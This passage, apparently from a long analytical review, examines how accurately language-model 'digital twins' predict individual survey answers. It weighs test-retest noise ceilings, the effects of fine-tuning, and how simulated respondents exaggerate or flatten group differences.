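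This is weaker evidence about preferences than the scores suggest. Only about 4% of the test questions were about attitudes, values or personality, while about two thirds were about migration, housing, work or income. Facts about a person's life often follow from one another (knowing that someone is retired, for instance, answers many questions about their current job), but opinions are seldom so closely linked.

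### Why the studies seem to disagree

Peng and colleagues concluded that digital twins are not ready for practical use. Park and colleagues consider rich personas a promising way to simulate specific people, but say their findings don't establish that simulations can replace human respondents. Some of Park's group have a financial interest in such simulations. Three founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour and that, according to Kinzinger and Hartmann, raised $100 million in February 2026. A fourth owns part of Simile, and a fifth co-founded a similar company. The group designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

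Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies score predictions, as Ahn and colleagues found for the two tests of the twins. Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 interview study calculated correlations across questions instead of across people. The revised version of that study still contains correlations that are hard to interpret. For example, the demographic personas' predictions correlated at 0.73 with participants' personality scores, but their average error was no smaller than that from predicting the average score for everyone.

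Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Park and colleagues repeated a test from the 19 studies on their own data and got the opposite result. In the original test, the twins' answers were closer to those of an empty persona, a simulation with no information about the person, than to those of the people they represented. Park and colleagues' simulations, built from interviews and survey answers, agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the empty persona 64% of the time.

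A better model doesn't seem to be the reason either. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original records. Ordinary GPT-4.1, with its randomness turned down, gave the best overall results, and its correlation was only 0.232. GPT-4o, an older model, gained at least as much from the interviews in 2024 as Claude Opus 5.5 did in 2026, although the two sets of questions differed slightly. Peng and colleagues did not try Claude Opus 5.5, so their tests don't completely rule out the model as a cause.

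In 2026, Park and colleagues found that survey answers worked as well as interviews for predicting a person's responses. In 2024 they had found interviews better, with simulations based on them scoring 85% of people's own consistency, compared with 76% for simulations based on survey and game answers. But in the 2024 test, which covered 100 participants, they removed every answer in the same category as the question. In 2026 they removed only the survey questions that the model was answering, so it could use the person's answers to related ones. The model had also changed, which may explain part of the difference, but the results suggest that related answers help a great deal.

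The most plausible explanation is therefore how closely the test questions resemble the record. In the interview study, the record covered the same areas of life as the survey, and the survey answers came from the same questionnaire. In the German panel, the random division of questions makes it almost certain that many test questions closely resemble ones in the persona. The 19 studies, by contrast, asked about new subjects, such as hiring algorithms and online targeting, while nearly three quarters of the questions in the record were personality scales or tests of reasoning.

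The economic games fit this pattern, since neither the interview nor the survey involved dividing money. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth conducting to predict answers about exercise. Kinzinger and Hartmann offer a slightly different explanation, that each question in the German panel reveals more about the individual than the personality and reasoning items in Twin-2K-500 do, but they did not test it.

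If accuracy depends on how similar the question is to the record, an assistant that remembers its user's past requests should predict well when a new request resembles them and much less well when it doesn't. None of these studies varied only that similarity while keeping the people, the model and the scoring method the same. The German panel would suit such a test because its questions already fall into ten topics. A researcher could remove a whole topic from the personas, instead of questions scattered across all ten, and measure how accurate the predictions remain.

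## How much of the error could any predictor avoid?

A prediction about one person can be wrong for three reasons. The person's answer may depend partly on chance or mood, so that they would answer differently next month. The record of the person may contain nothing relevant to the question. Or it may contain something relevant that the model fails to use. Any of these limits can be called a "ceiling", but a better model helps only with unused information, a richer record helps only with missing information, and neither helps with noise in the person's answers.

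Ahn and colleagues used repeated answers to estimate the noise. Their other results give a rough idea of how much of the remaining error comes from missing information and how much from unused information.

### A score for deviations alone

To find out what a model knows about individuals, Ahn and colleagues put all answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtract the human item mean from both the person's answer and the model's prediction. If the item mean is 50, Ruth answers 70 and the model predicts 60, her real deviation is +20 and the predicted one is +10. They then calculate a single correlation over every pairing of a person with a question, and square it:

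de-meaned *R*² = (correlation between real and predicted deviations)²

The result is the share of the variance in people's deviations that the predictions explain after the best possible rescaling. A model whose predicted deviations were always half the real ones would therefore score 100%. A model that predicted the item mean for everyone would score 0%, because it would predict no deviations.

Errors in predicting averages can still lower the score. If a model's predictions for one question are 20 points too high for everyone, all its predicted deviations on that question shift upwards. Removing such shifts raised GPT-4.1's score on Peng and colleagues' 19 studies from 4.4% to 5.7%.

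Ahn and colleagues applied the score to predictions from four datasets. Two involve the Twin-2K-500 participants. The third, released by Argyle and colleagues, contains GPT-3's answers to four political questions from the American National Election Studies. The fourth, SocSci210, contains 210 social science experiments. Its creators fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 170 of them, and the table shows how the model did on the other 40.

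| Dataset | Model | De-meaned *R*² | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 studies | GPT-4.1 | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| Election studies | GPT-3 | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The accuracy measures differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In every row, using other people's average answer as the prediction was more accurate than the model.

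The models' predictions did account for some of the individual deviations. A likely reason for their lower accuracy is that their average predictions were off. On the 19 studies, GPT-4.1's average prediction for a question was 8.6 points away from the human average. An error that size can easily outweigh the accuracy gained from predicting a little about each person. Someone with a few human answers to the question could start from the mean of those answers and add part of the deviation that the model predicts for each person.

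### How much of a deviation recurs

The Twin-2K-500 participants answered 49 suitable questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues treat each deviation as the sum of a part that recurs and a part that doesn't:

deviation on the first occasion = stable signal + first noise

deviation on the second occasion = stable signal + second noise

If the noise in each deviation is unrelated to the signal and to the noise in the other, the two deviations correlate only because they share the signal. Their correlation, 0.612, then equals the signal's share of the variance, so 61.2% of the variance was stable signal and 38.8% was noise.

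The stable signal also has two parts. Suppose Ruth's stable deviations on three questions are +15, +5 and −5. Their average, +5, is her general tendency to answer higher than other people. The remainders, +10, 0 and −10, are her person-by-item signal. In the real data, general tendencies made up 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points, and the person-by-item signal made up the other 54.8. Most of the stable differences between participants are therefore specific to the question.

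GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a third of the variance in general tendencies but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. The person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 88% of the first and 58% of the second. It falls short of 100% because the earlier answer is also noisy. With 54.8 parts of person-by-item signal to about 37.5 parts of noise, we would expect the earlier answer to recover 54.8/92.3, or 59%, of that signal, close to the measured 58%.

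The model never saw these earlier answers, and an assistant usually won't have one for a new request either. The 58% is therefore proof that the signal exists, but not a realistic target for questions the person has never been asked.

Even a predictor that knew a person's stable signal exactly would have a correlation of only √0.612, or about 0.78, with a single answer, because the answer contains noise. GPT-4.1-mini's 5.3% corresponds to a correlation of 0.23. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) applies the same square-root rule to the average ratings of whole societies. The limit there is 0.90, because averaging many people's answers removes much of the noise.

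The same figures show how much error a predictor could avoid. On the scale from 0 to 100, the variance of deviations was 677, so predicting the item mean for everyone has a typical error of √677, or 26 points. (Typical error here is the square root of the mean squared error.) A predictor that explains a share *R*² of the variance, with its deviations scaled as well as possible, reduces this to:

typical error = 26 × √(1 − *R*²)

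| Prediction | Variance explained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Item mean for everyone | 0% | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini's predictions, rescaled | 5.3% | 25.3 |
| The person's earlier answer, rescaled | 37.5% | 20.6 |
| Perfect knowledge of the stable signal | 61.2% | 16.2 |

On these questions, even a perfect predictor could avoid only 38% of the typical error left by guessing the average. GPT-4.1-mini's information about individuals was enough to avoid less than 3% of it.

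This limit assumes that the noise is unrelated to anything the predictor knows. That is reasonable for a predictor using a survey record from weeks earlier, but less so for an assistant that has just read its user's messages. If the user has had a bad day, the assistant might predict some of the variation counted as noise. The limit could also be wrong in the other direction, because participants who remember and repeat their first answer will seem more stable than they are.

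The estimate also comes from a single dataset, whose repeated questions came mostly from classic experiments on judgement. Stability may differ for other kinds of preference, such as ratings of AI responses. Participants in the 19 studies answered only once, so Ahn and colleagues applied the 61.2% figure to them. On that assumption, GPT-4.1 recovered 9% of the person-by-item signal. If only 30% of the variance in those studies were stable, the model would have recovered about a quarter of the signal and would still have missed most of it.

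### Consistency is not the limit on accuracy

Studies often compare a model's accuracy with test-retest agreement, as if nobody could predict people better than they repeat themselves. Suppose that whenever someone faces a certain choice, they pick A with probability 0.85 and B with probability 0.15. They will give the same answer twice with this probability:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

Yet a predictor that always says A is right 85% of the time, and dividing that by test-retest agreement gives a score of 114%. The score can exceed 100% because the predictor always names the more likely answer, while the person's second answer is another random draw and is sometimes the less likely one. A simulator that draws from each group's true distribution has the same disadvantage.

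If a person chooses each option with a fixed probability, independently each time, the best possible accuracy lies between the test-retest agreement rate and its square root. The best predictor always guesses the most likely option, so its accuracy equals that option's probability. The agreement rate is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the options, which is at most the highest probability and at least the square of the highest probability. The same bounds hold when accuracy and agreement are averaged over people and questions.

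In the revised interview study by Park and colleagues, participants repeated 79.5% of their answers. Under these assumptions, the best possible accuracy was between 79.5% and 89%. Predicting from the interviews, rather than always predicting the most common answer, achieved half of the possible improvement if the limit is 79.5%, but a third if it is 89%.

Dividing accuracy by test-retest agreement also gives a predictor credit for guessing the average answer, which is why the item mean could score higher on that ratio than Toubia and colleagues' twins. Fudenberg and colleagues' completeness measure removes this credit, but calculating its denominator requires knowing the best possible accuracy, which is not the same as the agreement rate.

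Noise also makes it hard to compare good predictors. Recommender systems predict how users will rate films or products, and inconsistent ratings limit their accuracy. Researchers in the field call this limit the magic barrier. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) argues that the barrier is itself uncertain, and that systems close to it become hard to tell apart.

Current twins are a long way from that point, but they tend to be less accurate on questions that people answer inconsistently. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.64 between people's consistency and a model's accuracy across 68 Twin-2K-500 questions. It suggests that ambiguous wording causes both the inconsistent answers and the model's errors. The correlation could also arise because nearly everyone gives the same answer to some questions, which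 makes that answer easy to repeat and to guess.

### Missing or unused information?

To see how well the records could predict deviations, Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting noise. They used the same records that were in the twins' personas and tested the regression on people whose data had not been used to fit it. It explained 15.4% of the variance in deviations in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. In the 19 studies, it explained 9.0%, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4.1.

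For Twin-2K-500, this gives a rough division of the variance:

| Part of the variance in deviations | Share |
|---|---|
| Explained by GPT-4.1-mini | 5.3% |
| Further share explained by the regression | 10.1% |
| Stable, but explained by neither | 45.8% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The second row is the best evidence that the model had information it did not use. However, the regression learned from other people's answers to the same question it was predicting, so it could pick up links between personality scores and choices, including ones that nobody could have guessed beforehand. Some of the information the model left unused may be impossible to use for a request that no user has rated.

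The third row includes the effect of information missing from the records, but probably other things too. A linear regression misses complicated patterns, and one trained on about 2,000 people may miss subtle ones. As far as these methods can show, 45.8% is therefore an upper estimate of how much is due to missing information.

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) found a similar gap in a 2024 European Union survey. Four models answered 18 questions about AI on behalf of more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. The people's profiles were fairly rich, covering demographics, occupation, contact with AI at work, financial difficulties and trust in institutions. The researchers averaged the answers into three scales, for general attitudes to AI, its effects on work and particular uses in the workplace.

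Across people, the models' predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.29 to 0.40. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.50 to 0.54 with the same information, and a regularised linear regression reached 0.46 to 0.52. Both methods also learned from other respondents' answers. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues describe them as a reference, not an upper bound, since a better method might extract more.

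One experiment avoids the problem of unequal training. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, rewrote the records of 100 Twin-2K-500 participants as profiles with three headings: background, how the person makes decisions and how they evaluate things. Two small GPT-5.4 models were 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points more accurate with these profiles than with the raw survey transcripts. The profiles came from the same answers, so the models had apparently not used all the information in the transcripts. But the gain is small, and accuracy can also rise because a model gets better at guessing the average.

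How much a model recovers depends heavily on the question. Ahn and colleagues split the repeated questions into three sets. In one, participants stated their own support for ten policies, and in another, they estimated the public's support for the same policies. The figures below are percentages of the variance in deviations within each set.

| Questions | Person-by-item signal | Recovered by GPT-4.1-mini | Recovered by the earlier answer |
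|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Estimates of public support | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| The other 29 questions | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

The model recovered about a quarter of the signal for people's own policy views and almost none for the 29 other questions. Those questions had nearly as much signal to recover, so noise can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't show whether the records contained too little information about those 29 questions or the model failed to use it.

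The election data show a similar contrast. GPT-3's predictions explained 21% of the variance in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 0.05% in patriotism. GPT-3 was given each person's other answers, and party and ideology help predict each other.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested this idea more directly. They first examined 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500 in which each participant saw one of two versions of a task. They compared each person only with others who saw the same version, so that predicting the effect of the wording would not raise the correlation between twins and people. The median correlation was 0.028. In one experiment on how the framing of a choice affects decisions, the wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94. The twins reproduced the effect fairly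 well, but their correlation with the individual participants was 0.003.

They then tested predictions of how Democrats and Republicans see each other and think the other side sees them, a subject on which a person's party should matter a great deal. Correlations were higher, averaging 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.22 for the newer GPT-5.4. Of two Qwen models, the newer one did slightly worse. Relevant information helped more than a newer model, but even with both, the predictions explained only about 5% of the variance.

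A person's answers to related questions can help more. In *Aplaud*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 predict people's answers to four opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center and to the General Social Survey. Adding a person's five most relevant earlier answers to their profile raised accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points, depending on the survey.

A large record of someone's answers helps less when the new questions are on other subjects. In the 19 studies, demographics alone captured person-by-item signal equal to 3.1% of the variance in deviations, and adding hundreds of the person's other answers raised this to only 4.3%.

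The other models that Peng and colleagues tried were not clearly better than GPT-4.1 by de-meaned *R*² either. A newer, stronger model might well extract more from the same records, but it couldn't supply facts that the records don't contain.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning on human answers led models to recover less of the available information in both of the direct comparisons that Ahn and colleagues made. The first used a version of GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned on the participants' original survey answers and tested on the 19 studies. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance in deviations. Most of the added variation from person to person was unrelated to how the real people differed.

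Fine-tuning also increased the model's error in predicting averages from 8.6 to 20.3 points. Peng and colleagues noticed that the fine-tuned model followed instructions less well, so a better training procedure might have avoided some of the damage. The fine-tuned model did recover slightly more of people's general tendencies to answer high or low.

The second comparison used a version of GPT-4.1-mini that Toubia and colleagues lightly fine-tuned on data from 500 people. The spread of its answers rose from 58% to 72% of the human spread, but the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 5.7% to 0.5% of the variance.

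SocSci210 shows that testing a fine-tuned model on experiments used in its training can be misleading. A version of Qwen trained to reproduce people's answers explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations in the 170 training experiments, but only 0.7% in the 40 new ones. A version trained to prefer people's real answers over alternatives did better on the new experiments, at 1.8%. GPT-4o-mini scored the same without any such training, though this comparison is indirect because it is a different model from the one that was fine-tuned.

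Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends partly on its purpose. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, wanted accurate population averages. Without correction, their simulated answers missed the true averages by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. Correcting the estimates with 100 real answers reduced the error to about 3% to 5%, and they recommend using most of a limited supply of human answers for correction instead of fine-tuning. The correction suits a pollster, but it adjusts only the estimated average and adds no information about any individual.

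Training a small part of the model separately for each person looks more promising. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on everybody's answers, which identified a limited number of useful ways to vary its behaviour. They then gave each person a small set of numbers that control how strongly each variation applies, and trained those numbers on that person's answers, typically 20 to 40 of them.

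With Llama 2 as the underlying model, the best version of Li and colleagues' method beat all five kinds of shared fine-tuning on each of the five surveys, leading the strongest of them by 0.6 to 6.1 percentage points. With a Mistral model, it won on four surveys but lost by 10 points on the General Social Survey. They did not report how well predicting the most common answer for everyone would have scored. Their test questions came from the same surveys as the training answers, so the gains may be smaller when a user raises a new subject.

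## When does a prediction turn into a stereotype?

A model that has only demographic facts about someone can reasonably predict the average answer among similar people. But having so little information doesn't justify exaggerating how much groups differ. If 80% of a group favours a policy but 95% of the members the model simulates do, the model is wrong about the group, and it could be more accurate without learning more about any individual.

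Researchers often describe both as stereotyping, and some of their measures can't tell the two apart. Here are four ways to predict the answers in the earlier example of two equal groups:

| | Yes in A | Yes in B | Gap | Variance within groups | Eta-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 0.20 | 17% |
| Group average, as a number | 0.8 | 0.4 | 40 points | 0 | 100% |
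| Group's majority answer | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 0 | 100% |
| Varied answers, gap too wide | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 0.15 | 38% |
| Varied answers, gap too narrow | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 0.23 | 4% |

Eta-squared is the share of the variance in a model's predictions that lies between groups. A predictor that gives everyone their group's average gets the gap between groups exactly right, but its eta-squared is 100% because its predictions don't vary within groups. Predicting each group's majority answer, which is the best single guess here, also gives 100%, but makes the gap 2.5 times too wide. A high eta-squared therefore doesn't prove that a model is mistaken about the groups, though acting on a group average may still be morally objectionable.

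### Exaggerated differences in simulated surveys

Over-determination means that group membership predicts a model's answers better than it predicts real people's. Chen and colleagues measured it by taking the share of variation in the model's answers that group membership accounts for (eta-squared) and subtracting the same share for real people. On the US survey, political views accounted for about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%.

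These are extreme cases. When the models gave a single answer per person, the median difference was between 3 and 8 percentage points on the US survey, depending on the model, and between 3 and 14 on the world survey. Larger models did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher median difference than Claude Haiku 4.5 on both surveys, and Llama 70B had a higher one than Llama 8B.

Chen and colleagues also examined how this could affect a company or campaign that uses simulated people to decide which group to target. For each question, they calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale. In Sonnet's answers, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times the real gap on the US survey and 2.5 times on the world survey. The highest group in Sonnet's answers differed from the real highest group in 50% of the US comparisons and 72% of the world ones.

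Some of the differences between the models' groups hardly exist among real people. In 28% of the world comparisons, Sonnet's groups were at least 25 points apart when the real groups differed by 10 points or less. For Haiku and the larger Llama, this figure was as high as 41%. For example, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, but Sonnet's answers for those groups differed by 74 points.

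These targeting figures for Sonnet come from a prompt with instructions to predict how one specific person would answer and to reply with a single option. As the table shows, the best possible guesser can also make gaps 2.5 times too wide under those instructions. Chen and colleagues tested the accuracy of a demographic lookup table but didn't calculate its eta-squared or gaps, so we can't tell how much of the exaggeration comes from picking the most likely answer.

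Sample size is another problem. The human figures come from the full surveys, but the model figures come from about 100 people per question. Eta-squared tends to be too high in small samples, because groups differ by chance. If answers had nothing to do with the grouping, we would still expect:

eta-squared = (number of groups − 1) / (number of people − 1)

With seven political categories and 100 people, this is 6/99, or about 6%, which is large compared with the medians above. With two sexes, it is about 1%. A poll of 100 real people could also easily give the wrong target group, especially when the leading groups are nearly tied. Chen and colleagues don't report how often this would happen.

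Neither problem is likely to explain the result for banks. The share of people with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across the seven political categories. With groups this similar, the best guess is probably the same for nearly everyone, so a good guesser's answers would show little or no political difference.

Chen and colleagues' other prompt is a fairer test because it asked for the probability of each answer, so the model could express disagreement within a group. If the index captures the full spread within each group, as they describe, perfect probabilities would score zero. The median was still positive for every model on both surveys. It ranged from 3 to 10 percentage points, excluding the smaller Llama and Haiku's results on the world survey, where many outputs were unusable.

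On the US survey, the probabilities also added up to nearly the right overall distribution, so their total variance must have been about right. The higher eta-squared must therefore come mainly from wider gaps between groups. If groups really account for 5% of the variance in a question, raising that to 15% triples the variance between them and makes the gaps about 1.7 times as wide. This exaggerates group differences, but much less than in the bank example. It also reduced accuracy only slightly on the US survey, where the typical probability of a person's actual answer was about 43% for Sonnet and 44% for the lookup table.

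### Answers close to the group's centre

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) looked instead at where each person's predicted answers fall relative to their group. They had seven models, including GPT-5.1, answer 55 World Values Survey questions for each of 1,000 people who took the survey. The models answered with no information about the person, with a demographic profile (age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigrant status), or after reading a conversation between the person and a chatbot.

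A group's centre in this study is the median answer to each question among its members. The homogenization rate is the share of people for whom this is true:

distance from model's answers to group centre < distance from person's own answers to group centre

Zhong and colleagues calculated the rate separately for groupings by each of six attributes and averaged the results. Replacing the model with a randomly chosen member of the group gives a rate of about 50%, because two random members are equally likely to be the one closer to the centre. With profiles, six of the seven models exceeded this baseline, and Qwen2.5-72B had the highest rate, at 83%.

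But a predictor that gave everyone exactly their group's central answers would score close to 100%, and so would most good predictors that use some information about the individual. Suppose someone's answer is 20 points above the centre, and a predictor with partial information estimates 10 points above. That estimate is more accurate than the group average, yet it counts as a pull towards the centre. Only a predictor whose answers vary about as much as real people's is likely to score near 50%, and a faithful simulation of that kind predicts individuals badly.

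A low rate can also result from bad predictions. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate, 28%, and was the least accurate of the seven models when given profiles. Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between a person's predicted and real answers across questions. Profiles improved accuracy for five models, by 0.03 to 0.27, but Zhong and colleagues didn't compare this with predicting the average answer for everyone, which does well on this kind of correlation.

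To check whether the pull was towards the person's own group and not just towards the middle of the scale, the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. For five models, the real labels gave a significantly higher rate than the shuffled ones on all six attributes. This shows that the answers followed the demographic profile, but even an ideal prediction from that profile would do so, so the test doesn't show that the models followed it too closely.

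When a conversation replaced the profile, the homogenization rate fell in every model, from an average of 66% to 44%. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that conversation preserves more of the individual. However, GPT-5 wrote the user's messages, which were requests for career or investment advice, from the same demographic profile, so they couldn't contain evidence about the real person's values beyond what the profile implied. Five of the seven models became less accurate with both kinds of conversation.

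The number of turns made a large difference for some models. GPT-5.1's rate was 85% after one turn of career advice and about 80% after three, but 24% after all five. This suggests that enough detail, even if another model invented it, can displace a demographic label. Zhong and colleagues also tried 80 real conversations from PRISM. For three of the four models tested, answers moved significantly further from the group centres, but the test didn't measure whether they agreed with the person's own answers.

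In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the profile together with some of the person's real values, such as scepticism about government. The homogenization rate rose from 81% to 93%. They suggest that the values acted as further clues to the person's group. The extra information may also have removed errors that had put some answers far from the centre. Without knowing how accurate the predictions were, we can't tell whether the model was ignoring the person or predicting their answers better.

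### Flatter groups and wider gaps

Saying that models "flatten" groups may mean two different things. Chen and colleagues use the word to mean erasing the differences between groups, and report finding the opposite. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) uses it to mean losing the variety of views within a group. A model can easily lose variety within groups while exaggerating the differences between them, because these are separate parts of the total variance.

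Zhong and colleagues measured both parts. In the table below, a ratio of 1 means the model's answers match real people's. Each cell gives the figure with a profile first, then the figure with a conversation.

| Model | Homogenization rate | Spread within groups | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% → 20% | 0.58 → 0.57 | 0.52 → 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% → 44% | 0.75 → 0.52 | 1.03 → 0.60 |
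| QwQ-32B | 67% → 52% | 1.04 → 0.72 | 1.77 → 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% → 47% | 0.49 → 0.44 | 1.40 → 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% → 40% | 0.57 → 0.47 | 1.40 → 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81% → 32% | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.95 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83% → 72% | 0.57 → 0.38 | 1.46 → 1.10 |

When given profiles, GPT-5.1 and Qwen2.5-72B had almost the same homogenization rate. But GPT-5.1 kept the differences between groups close to their real size, while Qwen made them nearly 50% larger. GPT-5.1 was mostly defaulting to the group average, while Qwen was also exaggerating how the groups differed.

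To see what this does to eta-squared, take a question on which groups account for 10 units of variance out of 100. The ratios apply to distances, so we square them to get variances:

| | Between groups | Within groups | Total | Eta-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 | 27 | 36 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21 | 29 | 50 | 42% |

GPT-5.1's eta-squared would more than double even if the model didn't exaggerate the gaps between groups. Qwen's would quadruple, while total disagreement in its simulated population would fall by half. This is why Pew Research Center, summarising studies of simulated respondents, can report that these respondents both stereotype groups and understate disagreement among the public.

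The table also casts doubt on the benefit of conversation, which reduced the differences between groups in all seven models but made members of the same group more alike in every model except GPT-5.1. In five models, including DeepSeek-V3, answers were on average closer to the group centre after a conversation, even though fewer people's answers counted as pulled towards it. This can happen because a minority with very unusual answers can strongly affect the average distance. The claim that conversation partly reverses stereotyping is therefore best supported for GPT-5.1, though that model's predictions became less accurate.

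### Are the parties too far apart or too close?

Shor and colleagues' paper is an unfinished draft, but it covers many more models. They simulated how over 17,000 Americans would answer 30 policy questions, then used the answers to place the real and simulated people on a single left–right scale. In 26 of 27 models, the simulated parties were further apart than the real ones, and in most they appear to have been more than twice as far apart. Regressions also showed that the models' answers depended heavily on party, but there was much less evidence that the models used other characteristics correctly.

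This evidence has the same weakness as Chen and colleagues' single answers. If 70% of Republicans support each of 30 policies, the most likely answer for any Republican on each policy is support. Simulating Republicans with these answers makes every one of them support all 30 policies, an extreme that few real Republicans reach.

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) built 1,000 artificial people from US census records, gave each of them political attitudes, and asked GPT-5.4 for the probability of each answer to 16 questions. Simulated Republicans leaned less to the right than real ones, and simulated Democrats leaned less to the left. The average error was 13.8 percentage points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, compared with 6.6 for the population as a whole, where errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

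The explanation is more likely to be that the census doesn't record party than that Morris and colleagues asked for probabilities, because Chen and colleagues did so too and still found exaggerated differences. Morris and colleagues predicted party, ideology and past vote from each person's demographics and location, using a separate statistical model for each. This may have created too many people with unusual combinations, such as Democrats who voted for Trump, and so made the parties look more alike before GPT-5.4 answered any questions. Morris and colleagues, however, blame the language model for much of the error. They did the work for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so competes with simulated ones.

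Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that models always exaggerate differences between groups. Zhong and colleagues' smallest Llama model also understated them, as did five of their seven models after a conversation.

### What richer records change

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, the revised version of their interview study, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing more about people reduces these distortions. One measure was ideological sorting, the average strength of the correlation between people's attitudes and their ideology. It was 0.26 among the participants and 0.57 in simulations that used only demographics. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced it to 0.38, closing about 60% of the gap.

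A correlation rises when attitudes vary less around the same trend, so some of this excess could come from falling back on the group average. Park and colleagues also report the spread of the answers, which was 0.70 of the human spread with demographics and 0.87 with the richer records. Multiplying the correlation by the spread gives a rough idea of how steeply attitudes change with ideology:

demographics: 0.57 × 0.70 / 0.26 = 1.5 times the real slope

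interviews and surveys: 0.38 × 0.87 / 0.26 = 1.3 times the real slope

This calculation is approximate because it uses averages over many questions. It suggests that the demographic simulations exaggerated the differences between liberals and conservatives by about 50%, less than the factor of two that the correlations suggest. The richer records removed about half of that exaggeration.

The richer records also lowered the average correlation between two attitudes from 0.36 to 0.21, compared with 0.12 among the participants. They closed between 46% and 64% of the gap between simulated people and participants on seven of eight distortions. The exception was in the economic games, where simulated people still chose the option that earned them the most money too often.

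Fine-tuning a Qwen model on interviews and surveys closed a median of 69% of the gap across the eight distortions, but only 28% when the training data described people by demographics alone. The amount of distortion before fine-tuning also depends on the model. GPT-4o, for example, showed little loss of spread even when given only demographics.

Peng and colleagues reported less encouraging results for rich records. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of twins with full records differed by an average of 0.132 from those of demographics-only twins, but by 0.252 from those of the real people. The researchers conclude that the twins rely heavily on demographics and underuse the other information. They may be right, but even an ideal predictor's answers would usually be closer to those of the demographics-only twins than to those of the real people.

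To see why, set the variance of real answers to 1 and measure distances as mean squared differences. Suppose an ideal prediction from demographics explains a share *D* of the variance, and an ideal prediction from the full record explains a larger share *F*. Then:

distance from full prediction to demographic prediction = *F* − *D*

distance from full prediction to real person = 1 − *F*

The full prediction is closer to the person only if *F* is greater than (1 + *D*)/2, so the prediction must explain more than half the variance. In these 19 studies, even a regression trained on other participants' answers explained only 9% of the variance in people's deviations. Peng and colleagues measured absolute differences, which have the same problem.

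The twins' answers were less spread out than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, for a similar reason. Ideal estimates that explain 9% of the variance would have only 30% of the human spread, measured as standard deviation, because the square root of 0.09 is 0.3. The twins had about 63% of the human spread, which was more than their accuracy justified for predicting individuals. The stronger evidence against these twins is that giving them full records hardly improved their accuracy over giving them demographics alone.

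The comparison with demographic predictions is hard to pass, so passing it is evidence that a simulation reflects the person and not just their demographic group. Park and colleagues ran a version that counted how often answers agreed. Simulations based on a paragraph the person had written agreed with the demographic prediction 15.6 percentage points more often than with the person. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with the demographic prediction.

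### Which groups models predict worse

Peng and colleagues trained a second model to predict, from each person's demographics, how accurate their twin would be. Twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, or moderate religious attendance.

This doesn't necessarily mean the language model has poorer information about the other groups. People with moderate views may give answers nearer the middle of the scale, where a cautious prediction is rarely far off. Some groups may also answer less consistently.

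Park and colleagues could check consistency because their participants answered twice. The table shows the percentage-point differences between the best and worst predicted groups in survey accuracy and in how often people repeated their own answers.

| Grouping | Demographics only | Interviews and surveys | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
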